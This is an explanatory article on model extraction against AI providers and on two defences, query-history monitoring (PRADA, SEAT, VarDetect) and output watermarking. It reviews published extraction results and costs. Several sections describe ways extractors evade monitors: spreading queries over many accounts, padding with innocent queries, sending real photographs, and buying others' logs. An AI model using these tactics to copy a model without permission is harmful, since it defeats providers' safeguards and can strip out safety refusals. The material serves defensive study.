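# Query-history monitoring and watermarking as defences against model extraction

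## Model extraction and what a provider can see

Model extraction means copying all or part of an AI model by using its answers to queries. A company that has trained a valuable model usually keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers. An extractor opens an account like any other customer, stores the answers and trains a second model on them. Researchers first developed the idea on small statistical models and image classifiers. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, reported campaigns of this kind against their large language models. Two of the proposed defences aim to catch the extractor. A provider can monitor what its customers ask over time. It can also watermark the model's answers with a hidden pattern that the holder of a secret key can test for, and later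 look for that pattern in suspected copies.

In model extraction, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model, which is served by a company called the provider. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an extractor with "black-box" access to a teacher M, who can submit an input x and read the output M(x) but cannot look inside the model. The extractor also has a query budget, which caps the number of queries. The extractor composes prompts, collects the teacher's answers, and adjusts the student M′ to minimise the sum of L(M′(x), M(x)) over all the collected pairs, where L measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's. The survey also counts recovering training examples and hidden prompts as extraction, but monitors and watermarks mostly address the narrower case of copying the model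 itself.

### Neither a break-in nor ordinary distillation

Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its answers, has the whole model. An extractor works from the model's answers instead, without access to the weights. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) point out in *PRADA* that a provider may secure a model against physical theft but must still leave the API open to paying customers, and the answers they receive leak information about the model. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, its account of a campaign in the summer of 2026, OpenAI stressed that the operators had manipulated interactions with the model without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

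Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it becomes extraction when the provider has not given permission. Developers routinely distil models with authorisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions that the leading laboratories distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Because authorised distillation and extraction use the same technique, a provider cannot necessarily tell them apart from a single query.

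Providers object to model extraction on grounds of lost investment and safety. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that a student model can learn a teacher model's skills, such as cybersecurity, without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse to help with an attack. The companies making this argument also stand to lose business to the copies, but the mechanism is plausible because refusals have to be learned separately and an extractor has no reason to collect examples of them.

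### Three aims

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies extractors' aims by how closely the copy, or student, has to match the original model, or teacher. Task accuracy is the probability that the student's answer is correct, and fidelity is the probability that it matches the teacher's, each over a stated distribution of inputs. The two aims conflict whenever the teacher makes mistakes. If a teacher classifies 95 out of 100 photographs correctly, an extractor who wants accuracy is satisfied with a student that gets at least 95 right, whichever ones it misses. An extractor who wants fidelity would ideally have a student that gets the same five wrong in the same way.

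The most ambitious aim is to recover the model's weights, but queries alone can never quite achieve this because many different sets of weights produce identical answers. In a common type of neural network, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out of it changes no answers, and neither does shuffling the neurons within a layer. At best, the extractor can recover one of these equivalent sets, producing a student that agrees with the teacher on every input.

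Extracting a model can take too many queries to be practical. Jagielski and colleagues prove that certain two-layer networks return zero except in a small region of their input space, and that finding this region takes on the order of p^k queries, where p is the number of values an input can take and 3k is the number of neurons in the layer. For ordinary image pixels, p is 256, so a layer of 12 neurons takes on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about 4.3 billion. However, they designed these networks to be hard to extract, and in the same paper they recovered the weights of other two-layer networks directly from high-precision answers. Zhao and colleagues judge that complete recovery is impractical for commercial language models with billions of parameters, but that partial recovery is a real risk.

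Whether an extractor needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. Someone who wants to use or sell the student needs little beyond accuracy. Someone doing what Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance needs fidelity, because they want a private copy to practise on, for example to find inputs that will fool the teacher. The campaigns of 2026 look like the first kind, since the targets Anthropic lists, such as coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning, are skills. An extractor who wants skills has no use for the teacher's peculiarities, including its watermark.

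### What the provider observes and what it controls

A provider has the full text of every query, the time it arrived and the account that sent it. It usually also has an IP address, a payment method and technical metadata about the request. Over weeks, these records form the query history of an account, or of a group of accounts the provider has linked. Anthropic relied heavily on the non-text data. It used shared payment methods and coordinated timing to link a set of accounts that it attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and request metadata to identify particular researchers there. In one prompt of the kind it saw, the user requests a data analysis with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business customer might type this, but it becomes suspicious when variants arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

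NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also recommends watching cruder signals: the ratio of usage to subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

Query volume alone is a poor way to distinguish extractors from heavy legitimate users. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) gives profiles of a distilling account and a heavy ordinary user, based on assumed values rather than measurements. The two are similar in sessions per day (about four for the distiller and five for the ordinary user) and requests per session (about 33 and 25). They differ more in timing and variety. The gaps between requests vary by about 8 seconds for the distiller and 45 for the ordinary user. The distiller's prompts also resemble one another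 far more, as expected when a program fills in a template. Because the profiles are assumptions, they show where researchers expect a difference but are not evidence that real extractors behave this way.

A query history does not record why a customer sent a query. Khilar (2026) found in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that a customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks just like a distiller to a monitor that sees only queries. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some resellers strip out user metadata before passing requests on, so the provider may not know who sent them either. Some extractors send no queries. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. In such cases, the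 query history contains only ordinary use by real customers.

The provider controls the answers its model returns. An image classifier's API can return only the top label or a probability for every label. Juuti and colleagues found that labels alone are enough to train an accurate student, while probabilities help an extractor craft inputs that the teacher misclassifies. Providers also limit or degrade their outputs to make copying less rewarding, by hiding a language model's reasoning, capping usage or subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers.

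### During the copying, or after it

Monitoring works while the extraction is under way, by comparing incoming queries with a reference set of normal ones and raising an alarm when the two differ too much. The queries it compares may come from one account, a group of accounts or the provider's whole traffic over a short interval, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) sets out, and the choice matters a great deal. If the alarm comes early, the provider can ban the accounts before the student model is finished. Anthropic says it caught one campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A late alarm is much less useful because the provider cannot recall answers that the extractor has already stored.

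A provider that uses watermarking must mark its answers before the extractor collects them. It can test for the mark only later, on a suspect model, which is any model it believes someone trained on the teacher's outputs. This kind of watermark does not prevent extraction, but it supplies evidence, perhaps for a lawsuit or a public accusation. Its advantage is that it works regardless of who sent the queries. A developer who buys other people's conversations leaves no query history of their own to monitor, but the text they buy is still marked if the provider marks everything it sends out.

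False positives also have different consequences under the two defences. If monitoring wrongly flags a paying customer, the provider cuts off the account, but the customer can complain and get it back. A false positive in a watermark test leads the provider to wrongly accuse a developer of copying.

### How often a test is wrong

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts, or innocent models, that a test flags. If a provider has a million honest accounts, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent will flag 1,000 of them. That rate is plausible, since Anthropic claims one below 0.1 per cent for the classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Any such figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a rate per request, per account or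 per week.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to establish. Khilar ran one monitor on 960 samples of innocent traffic and got no false alarms, which would normally put the true rate below about 0.3 per cent. But the samples came from only 24 weeks, and those from the same week shared homework deadlines and news events. With 24 independent trials instead of 960, Khilar could claim only that the rate was below about 12 per cent.

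Power is the share of guilty accounts or models that the test flags. If 500 accounts on the same service are extracting and the monitor flags 400 of them, its power is 80 per cent. But it also flags 1,000 innocent accounts, so most of the 1,400 flagged accounts are innocent. Because extractors are rare among customers, even a powerful test with a small false-positive rate can flag more innocent accounts than guilty ones. The provider can flag fewer honest customers by requiring stronger evidence, but it will then miss more extractors.

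A result's p-value is the probability that an innocent account or model would score at least as high by chance. For example, a watermark's secret key might sort all words at random into two halves, with the teacher model leaning towards one of them. About half the words in an unrelated model's text should fall into the favoured half. If 16 of 20 words from a suspect model do so, the p-value is about 0.006, which is the probability of getting 16 or more heads in 20 fair coin tosses. If 160 of 200 words do so, the proportion is the same but the p-value is less than one in a trillion, so a longer sample can provide much stronger evidence.

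A p-value of 0.006 means that a provider testing 1,000 innocent models should expect about six of them to score at least that well. It does not mean that the suspect has a 0.6 per cent chance of being innocent. To decide which models to flag, the provider sets a threshold in advance. If it flags only p-values below 0.001, its false-positive rate is at most 0.1 per cent, provided that words in innocent text behave like independent coin tosses. Real words do not, and much of the work on watermark tests addresses this problem.

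### The patient adversary

An extractor who understands monitoring has good reason to keep each account's suspicious traffic low, and can do so by sending queries slowly, mixing in ordinary ones or using many accounts. If one query in ten serves the extraction, for example, the other nine look like any other user's. Extractors also have other reasons to send few queries, since queries cost money and, as Juuti and colleagues note, an extractor may be short of realistic inputs.

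"Low volume" can mean few queries in total, per day or per account, and each kind challenges the defences differently. Suppose that training a good student model takes 100,000 answers. The extractor might settle for 5,000 and a weaker model. Alternatively, one account might send all 100,000 queries over a year, about 274 a day, or 10,000 accounts might send ten each and finish in an afternoon.

Sending few queries in total is the only one of these tactics that weakens both defences. The provider has less traffic to judge, and the student model trains on a smaller amount of watermarked text, so there may be less for a later watermark test to detect. The copy is also worse, by an amount that depends on the skill being copied and on what the student could already do.

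Spreading 100,000 queries over a year defeats a monitor that resets daily, but it is much less effective against one that keeps a long query history, because the total is the same. Monitors that learn what is normal from recent traffic are vulnerable. Khilar found that a campaign that grew slowly during the weeks used for calibration sharply cut the detection rate of every detector in the study. Pace makes no difference to a watermark, since the student model trains on the same answers either way.

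Monitoring is hardest when an attacker sends only a few queries from each account, since ten queries reveal almost nothing about the user. The provider first has to work out which accounts belong together, using payment and network data or, where those fail, similarities among the queries. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests within two days in the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026. That is about four requests per user, which makes a conspicuous spike in total traffic but is barely noticeable on any one account. A watermark works regardless of the number of accounts, provided that the same key marks the answers to all of them.

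## How few queries a useful copy can take

The 100,000 answers in that example were an assumption. Published extractions have used anything from a few dozen queries to tens of millions, depending mostly on what the extractor wanted to copy.

### A small model from a few dozen queries

Logistic regression is a statistical model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. It multiplies each of the input's d features by a weight, adds the results and a constant β to get a total z, and turns z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that anyone who receives the exact value of p can recover z, because z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the d weights and β, so it takes exactly d + 1 independent equations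 to determine them all.

With d = 2 the unknowns are w₁, w₂ and β. Suppose the extractor submits the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives the probabilities 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Undoing the last step gives totals of about 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. At (0, 0) both weighted terms are zero, so β = 0.5. The input (1, 0) gives w₁ + β = 2.5, so w₁ = 2, and (0, 1) gives w₂ + β = −0.5, so w₂ = −1. The extractor can now work out the teacher's answer to any input without another query. Two queries would not have been enough to determine all three unknowns. Neither would three inputs on a straight line, because the total at one of them follows from the totals at the other two.

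Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regressions on public datasets and extracted them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's price at the time, $0.50 per thousand queries, each extraction would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. An honest customer might easily send 41 queries in a minute, so a query history this short gives a monitor very little evidence of an attack.

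Larger models take more queries to copy. For a small neural network with 2,225 weights, a copy trained on 1,112 queries agreed with the original on 98.2 per cent of realistic test inputs, and one trained on ten times as many agreed on 99.96 per cent. On inputs drawn at random from the whole input space, agreement rose from 94.3 to 99.99 per cent. The extra queries therefore mattered most for unusual inputs, which an extractor who only wants accuracy on ordinary inputs can ignore.

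These numbers also depend on the API returning precise probabilities. When it returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to train a student that matched the teacher on more than 99 per cent of inputs. Withholding the probabilities did not prevent extraction, but it gave a monitor far more traffic to examine.

### One layer of a production language model

Solving for every weight does not work on a large language model, which takes text as input and returns answers of limited precision. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead recovered only the final layer, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, and its final layer converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The number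 h, called the model's hidden dimension or width, often indicates how large the whole model is.

The final layer leaks information because its output is much longer than its input. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the model's width, h, is typically a few thousand. The list of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions. Once someone has collected more than h such lists, every new one is a combination of the old ones, and counting the independent directions gives h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the count rose with each new list until it reached 2,048 and then stopped.

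The same lists also partly reveal the layer's weights. If W is the true table of weights, the extractor obtains W multiplied by an unknown h × h table.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layers of two of its smaller models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the figures but asked them not to publish these two widths. The researchers did not extract the final layers of these larger models, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

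The extractions cost little, but their query volume was conspicuous. Because the API returned only a few scores at a time, the ada extraction took up to 20 million queries and the babbage extraction up to 40 million. Even spread evenly over 1,000 accounts, the ada queries would come to as many as 20,000 per account.

The attack recovered only a small part of the model, which cannot write a sentence on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for this part and no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, whose calculations are not linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the model's answers don't reveal enough to recover those layers, whatever technique is used.

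The extraction relied on an option that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and was cheapest when that option was combined with another that returned exact log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues informed the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the extraction or make it more expensive. One of the paper's suggestions is to forbid customers from using both options in the same request, which makes the extraction about ten times as expensive. A provider can make such a change without knowing who the extractors are. It has no equivalent remedy against someone copying a skill, because that requires only the ordinary text answers that honest customers pay for.

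### A thousand reasoning traces

Many recent language models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 questions with traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

They tested the student on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It solved 8 before training and 15 afterwards, against 18 for the teacher. With a further technique that made it think longer, it solved 17. Training also raised its score from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent on MATH500, which consists of competition problems, and from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which consists of doctoral-level science questions. The AIME result is a rough measure because each problem is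 worth more than three percentage points, but scores rose on all three tests.

The provider would have seen far more than 1,000 queries. Muennighoff and colleagues first sent Gemini 59,029 questions and stored a trace for each. They discarded faulty results and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled from the remaining 24,496 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. A monitor would therefore have about 59,000 queries to detect, or about 59 per account if they were spread evenly across 1,000 accounts.

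Selecting the traces improved the student's score. A student trained on 1,000 random traces solved 11 of the AIME problems, while one trained on the selected 1,000 solved 15 and one trained on all 59,000 solved 16. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant. Most of the traces collected from Gemini were therefore unnecessary for training, although collecting them helped to identify the useful ones.

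Nobody has to repeat that work for the next teacher, because the question set is now public. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues put the same 1,000 questions to another model, DeepSeek R1, and trained a new student on its traces. This time the teacher supplied only 1,000 traces in total. Without the longer-thinking technique, the new student solved 17 of the problems from the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest it scored 50.0 per cent, against 26.7 per cent for the original s1.

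Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that so few examples suffice because the student's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and the traces merely activate it. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 Gemini solutions correct, which fits this explanation because it suggests the student learned a way of working more than a set of right answers. But if the explanation is right, s1 is weak evidence that 1,000 traces could transfer a skill the student largely lacked. s1 also covers a narrow range of skills, mainly mathematics and science, whereas the campaigns that Anthropic reported against Claude targeted several skills and ran to millions of exchanges.

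### What more traces buy

Comparing s1 with other students of similar size shows no clear relation between the number of training examples and quality. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were each trained on about 17,000 examples but scored 43.3 and 63.3 per cent on AIME 2024. LIMO scored 56.3 per cent with only 817 examples. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, distilled from R1 with 800,000 examples, scores 72.6 per cent in one of the s1 paper's tables and 58.3 per cent in another. On the 2025 contest it scored 49.6 per cent, almost the same as the student trained on 1,000 R1 traces. These models also had different teachers and training questions, so the number of examples is only one possible reason for the differences in score.

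Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, varied the number of queries while keeping the teacher and student the same. Their teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that hides its reasoning traces, and their student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the student on the teacher's answers and on reasoning that a separate model wrote to fit those answers.

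| Queries to the teacher | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (untrained student) | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| 5,000 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 77.6 | 43.7 |
| 15,000 | 80.8 | 44.5 |
| Teacher's own score | 91.4 | 85.1 |

JEEBench tests physics, chemistry and mathematics. After 5,000 queries, the student was better at these problems but worse than before at MATH500, so a small extraction can make a student worse at a task it already does well. The student improved less between 10,000 and 15,000 queries than between 5,000 and 10,000. Even after 15,000, it had closed just under half of the gap to its teacher on MATH500 and less than a third on JEEBench. Its coding score fell slightly as the number of queries grew. Elsewhere, the paper gives the MATH500 score for 10,000 queries as 76.0, which does not change the pattern.

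An extractor who makes fewer queries may therefore get a much worse copy, but money is hardly an obstacle, since the 10,000 queries cost $173.28.

### Answers without the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning, so that customers see only an answer and perhaps a short summary, makes direct copying much less effective. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small Qwen student scored 74.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on full traces, but 6.1 per cent after training on final answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, the scores were 44.2 and 10.4 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the student learning to skip its own working, as well as from the missing information.

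Zhang and colleagues found similar damage in a larger student. With DeepSeek R1 as the teacher, training on answers alone lowered the student's JEEBench score from 28.3 to 21.6 per cent, while training on R1's real traces raised it to 43.7. Summaries did not reliably help. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, training on its summaries and answers lowered the student's MATH500 score from 71.2 to 19.8 per cent.

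The helper model's reasoning repaired this damage, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini. The helper used for the scores in the table had learned from R1, which is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. A student trained directly on R1's traces scored 72.2 per cent on MATH500 and 43.7 per cent on JEEBench, so the 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini added about four or five points on one test and nothing on the other.

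Using a helper trained on a much weaker model gives a fairer measure of what the answers themselves contribute. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, the resulting student scored 73.2 and 31.6 per cent, respectively two and three points above the untrained student. With R1 as the teacher, the gain on JEEBench was eight points when the helper had summaries, but little more than one when it had only answers. Zhang and colleagues show that hiding traces does not stop extraction, although the gains are much smaller when measured against an untrained student than against one made worse by training on answers alone.

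*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also points out that better scores do not show that anyone has recovered the teacher's actual reasoning. An extractor who wants a skill does not need the original traces if invented ones teach it equally well. Hiding the original traces does not always work either. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Panfilov and colleagues that extracted hidden traces at scale.

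Invented reasoning could also weaken a watermark, because most of the text the student learns from comes from the extractor's own helper model, which does not apply the provider's mark. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a watermark in the answers would survive this process.

The costs below cover queries only, without the computing needed to train the student.

| Aim | Source | Queries | Cost | What the extractor obtained |
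|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Copy a logistic regression exactly | Tramèr and colleagues | 41 on average, 113 at most | Under $0.10 | All the weights |
| Copy a small neural network closely | Tramèr and colleagues | 11,125 | About $5.60 at Google's 2016 price | A student agreeing on 99.96% of test inputs |
| Recover part of a language model (ada) | Carlini and colleagues | Under 20 million | $4 | The width, and the final layer up to an unknown transformation |
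| Learn a model's width (gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct) | Carlini and colleagues | Under 40 million | $200 | One number |
| Copy reasoning skill, choosing the questions along the way | Muennighoff and colleagues | 59,029 | Not reported | A rise from 8 to 15 of 30 AIME problems |
| Copy reasoning skill with a ready-made question set | Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 traces | Not reported | A rise from 8 to 17 of 30 AIME problems |
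| Copy reasoning skill from answers and summaries | Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | $173.28 | A partial gain in mathematics and science, some of it owed to the helper model |

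## PRADA and the monitors that followed it

Copying a small model can take a few hundred queries or fewer, so a monitor has to recognise extraction early. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers built several monitors that try to do this using query histories. They tested them on decision trees and small image classifiers, with simulated customers. The reported detection rates are now dated and do not show how well a monitor would work on a language model's traffic.

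### Distances between one customer's queries

Juuti and colleagues released PRADA in 2018 and presented it at a security conference in 2019. It measures how far each of a customer's queries lies from that customer's earlier ones, then tests whether these distances follow a normal distribution. It does not judge whether any single query looks malicious.

To a computer, an image is a list of pixel values. To find the distance between two images, PRADA squares the difference at each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It then handles each new image in four steps:

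1. It notes the class that the teacher assigned to the image, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. It measures the distance to every image it has stored for that customer and class, and keeps the smallest. If it has stored none, it stores the new image and waits for the next.
2. It adds the smallest distance to a set D, which collects the customer's distances for all classes together.
3. It stores the new image for later comparisons only if the distance exceeds a cut-off for that class. The cut-off is one standard deviation below the mean distance for the images already stored, and it can rise but never fall. Near-copies of earlier images therefore add a distance to D but take up no storage.
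4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and calculates a statistic, W, from the rest. If W is below a threshold δ, it raises the alarm.

W comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check of whether a sample fits a normal distribution:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍₁₎, x₍₂₎ and so on are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and the aᵢ are constants that reflect how a normal sample of the same size typically spreads out. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances fit a normal distribution poorly.

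With only three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. If the distances are 1, 2 and 3, the top of the fraction is (0.707 × 2)² = 2 and the bottom is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so W = 1. If they are 1, 1 and 4, the top is 4.5 and the bottom is 6, so W = 0.75. The second W is lower because two identical distances and one much larger one fit a bell curve less well than three evenly spaced ones. PRADA does the same arithmetic with over 100 distances.

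Identical distances are a sign of extraction because extractors at the time had few real images and generated the rest of their queries by altering them. In a method by Papernot and colleagues, the extractor moves each pixel of an existing image up or down by a fixed step. If all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image change by 0.1, the new image lies √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 from the old one, whatever the picture shows. When thousands of queries are generated this way, their distances cluster at a few values and W falls.

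PRADA also requires honest customers' distances to be close to normally distributed. Juuti and colleagues justify this assumption with the mathematical result that the distance between two random points in a box is approximately normal. The result makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because real photographs are not random points and PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier query rather than to a random one. The support for the assumption therefore comes from experiments. PRADA will flag an honest customer whose distances are far from normal and miss an extractor whose distances happen to look normal.

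### When the alarm came

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two teachers. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. The other recognised 43 kinds of German road sign from GTSRB, a collection of photographs. They generated queries in four ways. Tramèr and colleagues' method starts with random pixels and then searches for images near the boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues' method takes fixed steps. Juuti and colleagues' own two methods take larger steps towards randomly chosen classes or change colours at random.

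| Queries sent before the alarm | Digits (δ = 0.96) | Signs (δ = 0.87) | Signs (δ = 0.90) | Signs (δ = 0.94) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random pixels, then boundary search | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Small fixed steps | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| Larger steps towards random classes | 130 | Missed | Missed | 440 |
| Random colour changes | Not tested | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| False-positive rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1%, leaving out one group of customers |

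These numbers mostly reflect when the extractor stopped sending innocent-looking images. The boundary search began after 5,000 random images, and the other extractions began with 100 real images of digits or 430 of road signs. In most cases PRADA raised the alarm within 40 queries of the switch to generated images. At the two lower thresholds for road signs, it never detected one extraction, because that extraction's larger steps happened to produce distances that fitted a normal distribution.

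When PRADA raised its alarm after 130 queries, the extractor had already learned a good deal about the digit model. A student trained on only the 100 real digits had an agreement score of 82.9 per cent with its teacher, and continuing to 102,400 queries would have raised the score to 97.9 per cent. The road-sign model was harder to copy. Its student scored 32.0 per cent on the real images alone, and at best 62.5 per cent after about 110,000 queries. PRADA therefore protected the road-sign model better, because the extractor still had more to learn when the alarm came.

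The false-positive rates understate how many honest customers would trigger an alarm. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest customers who sent 6,000 queries each, and divided each history into 120 blocks of 50 queries. The false-positive rate is the share of blocks that contained an alarm. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, an average customer would have about 0.7 flagged blocks in 6,000 queries, so a large share of honest customers could expect an alarm. The rates of zero occur at δ = 0.96 and δ = 0.87 because these are the thresholds at which the same simulated customers caused no false alarms, and new customers might behave differently.

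PRADA raised many false alarms on one simulated group of honest customers, self-driving cars that photograph the same road sign 30 times as they approach. Photographs of one sign lie close together and photographs of different signs lie far apart, so the distances do not form a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues found these false alarms at δ = 0.94, the only threshold that caught all four extractions of the road-sign teacher. The 0.1 per cent in the table excludes these cars. They concede that PRADA may not be reliable enough to deploy in every setting.

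### What it costs to evade PRADA

Juuti and colleagues also considered an extractor who knows both the algorithm and the threshold, and who adds useless queries to make the distances look normal. They estimated that this would take between three and ten extra queries for every useful one. A 1,600-query extraction of the digit model, for example, would need 14,274 more. They chose suitable distances directly, without finding images that would produce them, so the real number of extra queries could be higher. Several simple ways of generating such images failed.

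Other ways of evading PRADA don't need these extra queries. An extractor can choose a step size that happens to produce normal-looking distances, as in the extraction that PRADA missed, although this may produce a worse student. PRADA also never combines the sets D it keeps for different customers, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an extractor with enough accounts can circumvent it. They left defence against informed extractors to later work.

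Extractors who send real photographs do not have to evade PRADA. In Knockoff Nets, a method by Orekondy and colleagues, the extractor takes photographs from a large public collection and uses the teacher to label them. The photographs need not belong to any of the teacher's classes. The extractor does not generate them in fixed steps, so the distances between them do not show the spikes that PRADA detects.

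In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021) re-ran PRADA against extractors who sent generated images and extractors who sent photographs. The first teacher classified small photographs into the ten categories of CIFAR-10. After 500 queries, PRADA flagged 96.7 and 94.2 per cent of extractors using two image-generation methods, but only 4.4 and 1.6 per cent of those sending photographs from two other collections. With a second teacher, trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, it flagged none of the extractors who sent photographs, even after 1,000 queries.

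The extractions that PRADA missed were also the more successful ones. With 50,000 queries and full probabilities from the CIFAR-10 teacher, students trained on photographs reached about 79 to 80 per cent accuracy, while those trained on generated images reached 41 to 43 per cent. The teacher scored 94.4 per cent. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues were promoting a rival monitor, so we would expect their comparison to favour it, but PRADA's failure follows directly from what it measures.

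SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, also looks for images derived from one another, but without assuming a bell curve. It counts near-duplicate queries, which it finds with what *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes as a similarity encoder, a neural network that represents similar images by similar lists of numbers. The encoder undergoes adversarial training, in which it learns from examples altered to mislead it. SEAT is suited to detecting extractors who produce many variants of a few images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that it does not work against Knockoff Nets, because photographs from a large collection do not resemble one another. Honest customers might also be a problem for SEAT, since a camera in a car approaching a road sign produces near-duplicates too.

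### Comparing a customer's queries with normal ones

VarDetect, introduced in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), compares a customer's images with the teacher's training data to try to catch attackers who send photographs. It is built around a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and learns to reconstruct the image from it.

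They trained the autoencoder on the teacher's training images and on copies of those images with random noise added. The training pushes the codes of the clean images towards 0 in each of the 32 positions, and those of the noisy copies towards 5. They intended the code of any unfamiliar image to be closer to those of the noisy copies, even though the autoencoder has never seen an extractor's queries.

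For each account, VarDetect keeps the latest 100 queries and measures how far their codes differ from those of the training images. The measure, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

‖ (1/|A|) Σ φ(a) − (1/|B|) Σ φ(b) ‖

where A is the set of codes from the customer, B is the set from the training images, and φ turns each code into a longer description. Comparing the averages of these descriptions reveals differences in the spread and shape of the two sets as well as in their centres. VarDetect raises the alarm when the result exceeds a threshold. It ignores single odd images because honest customers occasionally send them.

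Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect with teachers that recognised clothing, road signs and house numbers. They gave each extractor a budget of 100,000 queries but blocked the account at the first alarm. Blocking was very effective against extractors who sent unrelated photographs. The student's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 12.2 per cent on clothing, from 94.0 to 6.7 per cent on road signs and from 92.6 to 15.7 per cent on house numbers. Blocking was less effective against an extractor who started with some real images of the right kind and altered them. On clothing, that student still reached 75.5 per cent, against 84.7 per cent without the monitor. It had presumably learned most of what it needed from the real images before the alarm, much as the student in the PRADA experiment did from the first 100 digits.

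VarDetect's accuracy depended on its threshold. At 0.25, it accepted customers whose images matched the training classes, but flagged honest customers who sent images of kinds of clothing or road sign that the training data lacked. At 0.5, it accepted these customers and still caught all three representative extractions. At 1.0, it missed the attackers who sent photographs for two of the three teachers. The paper gives the threshold for the blocking experiments as 0.25 in its main text and 0.5 in its appendix, so it is somewhat unclear how tolerant the monitor was of unusual customers.

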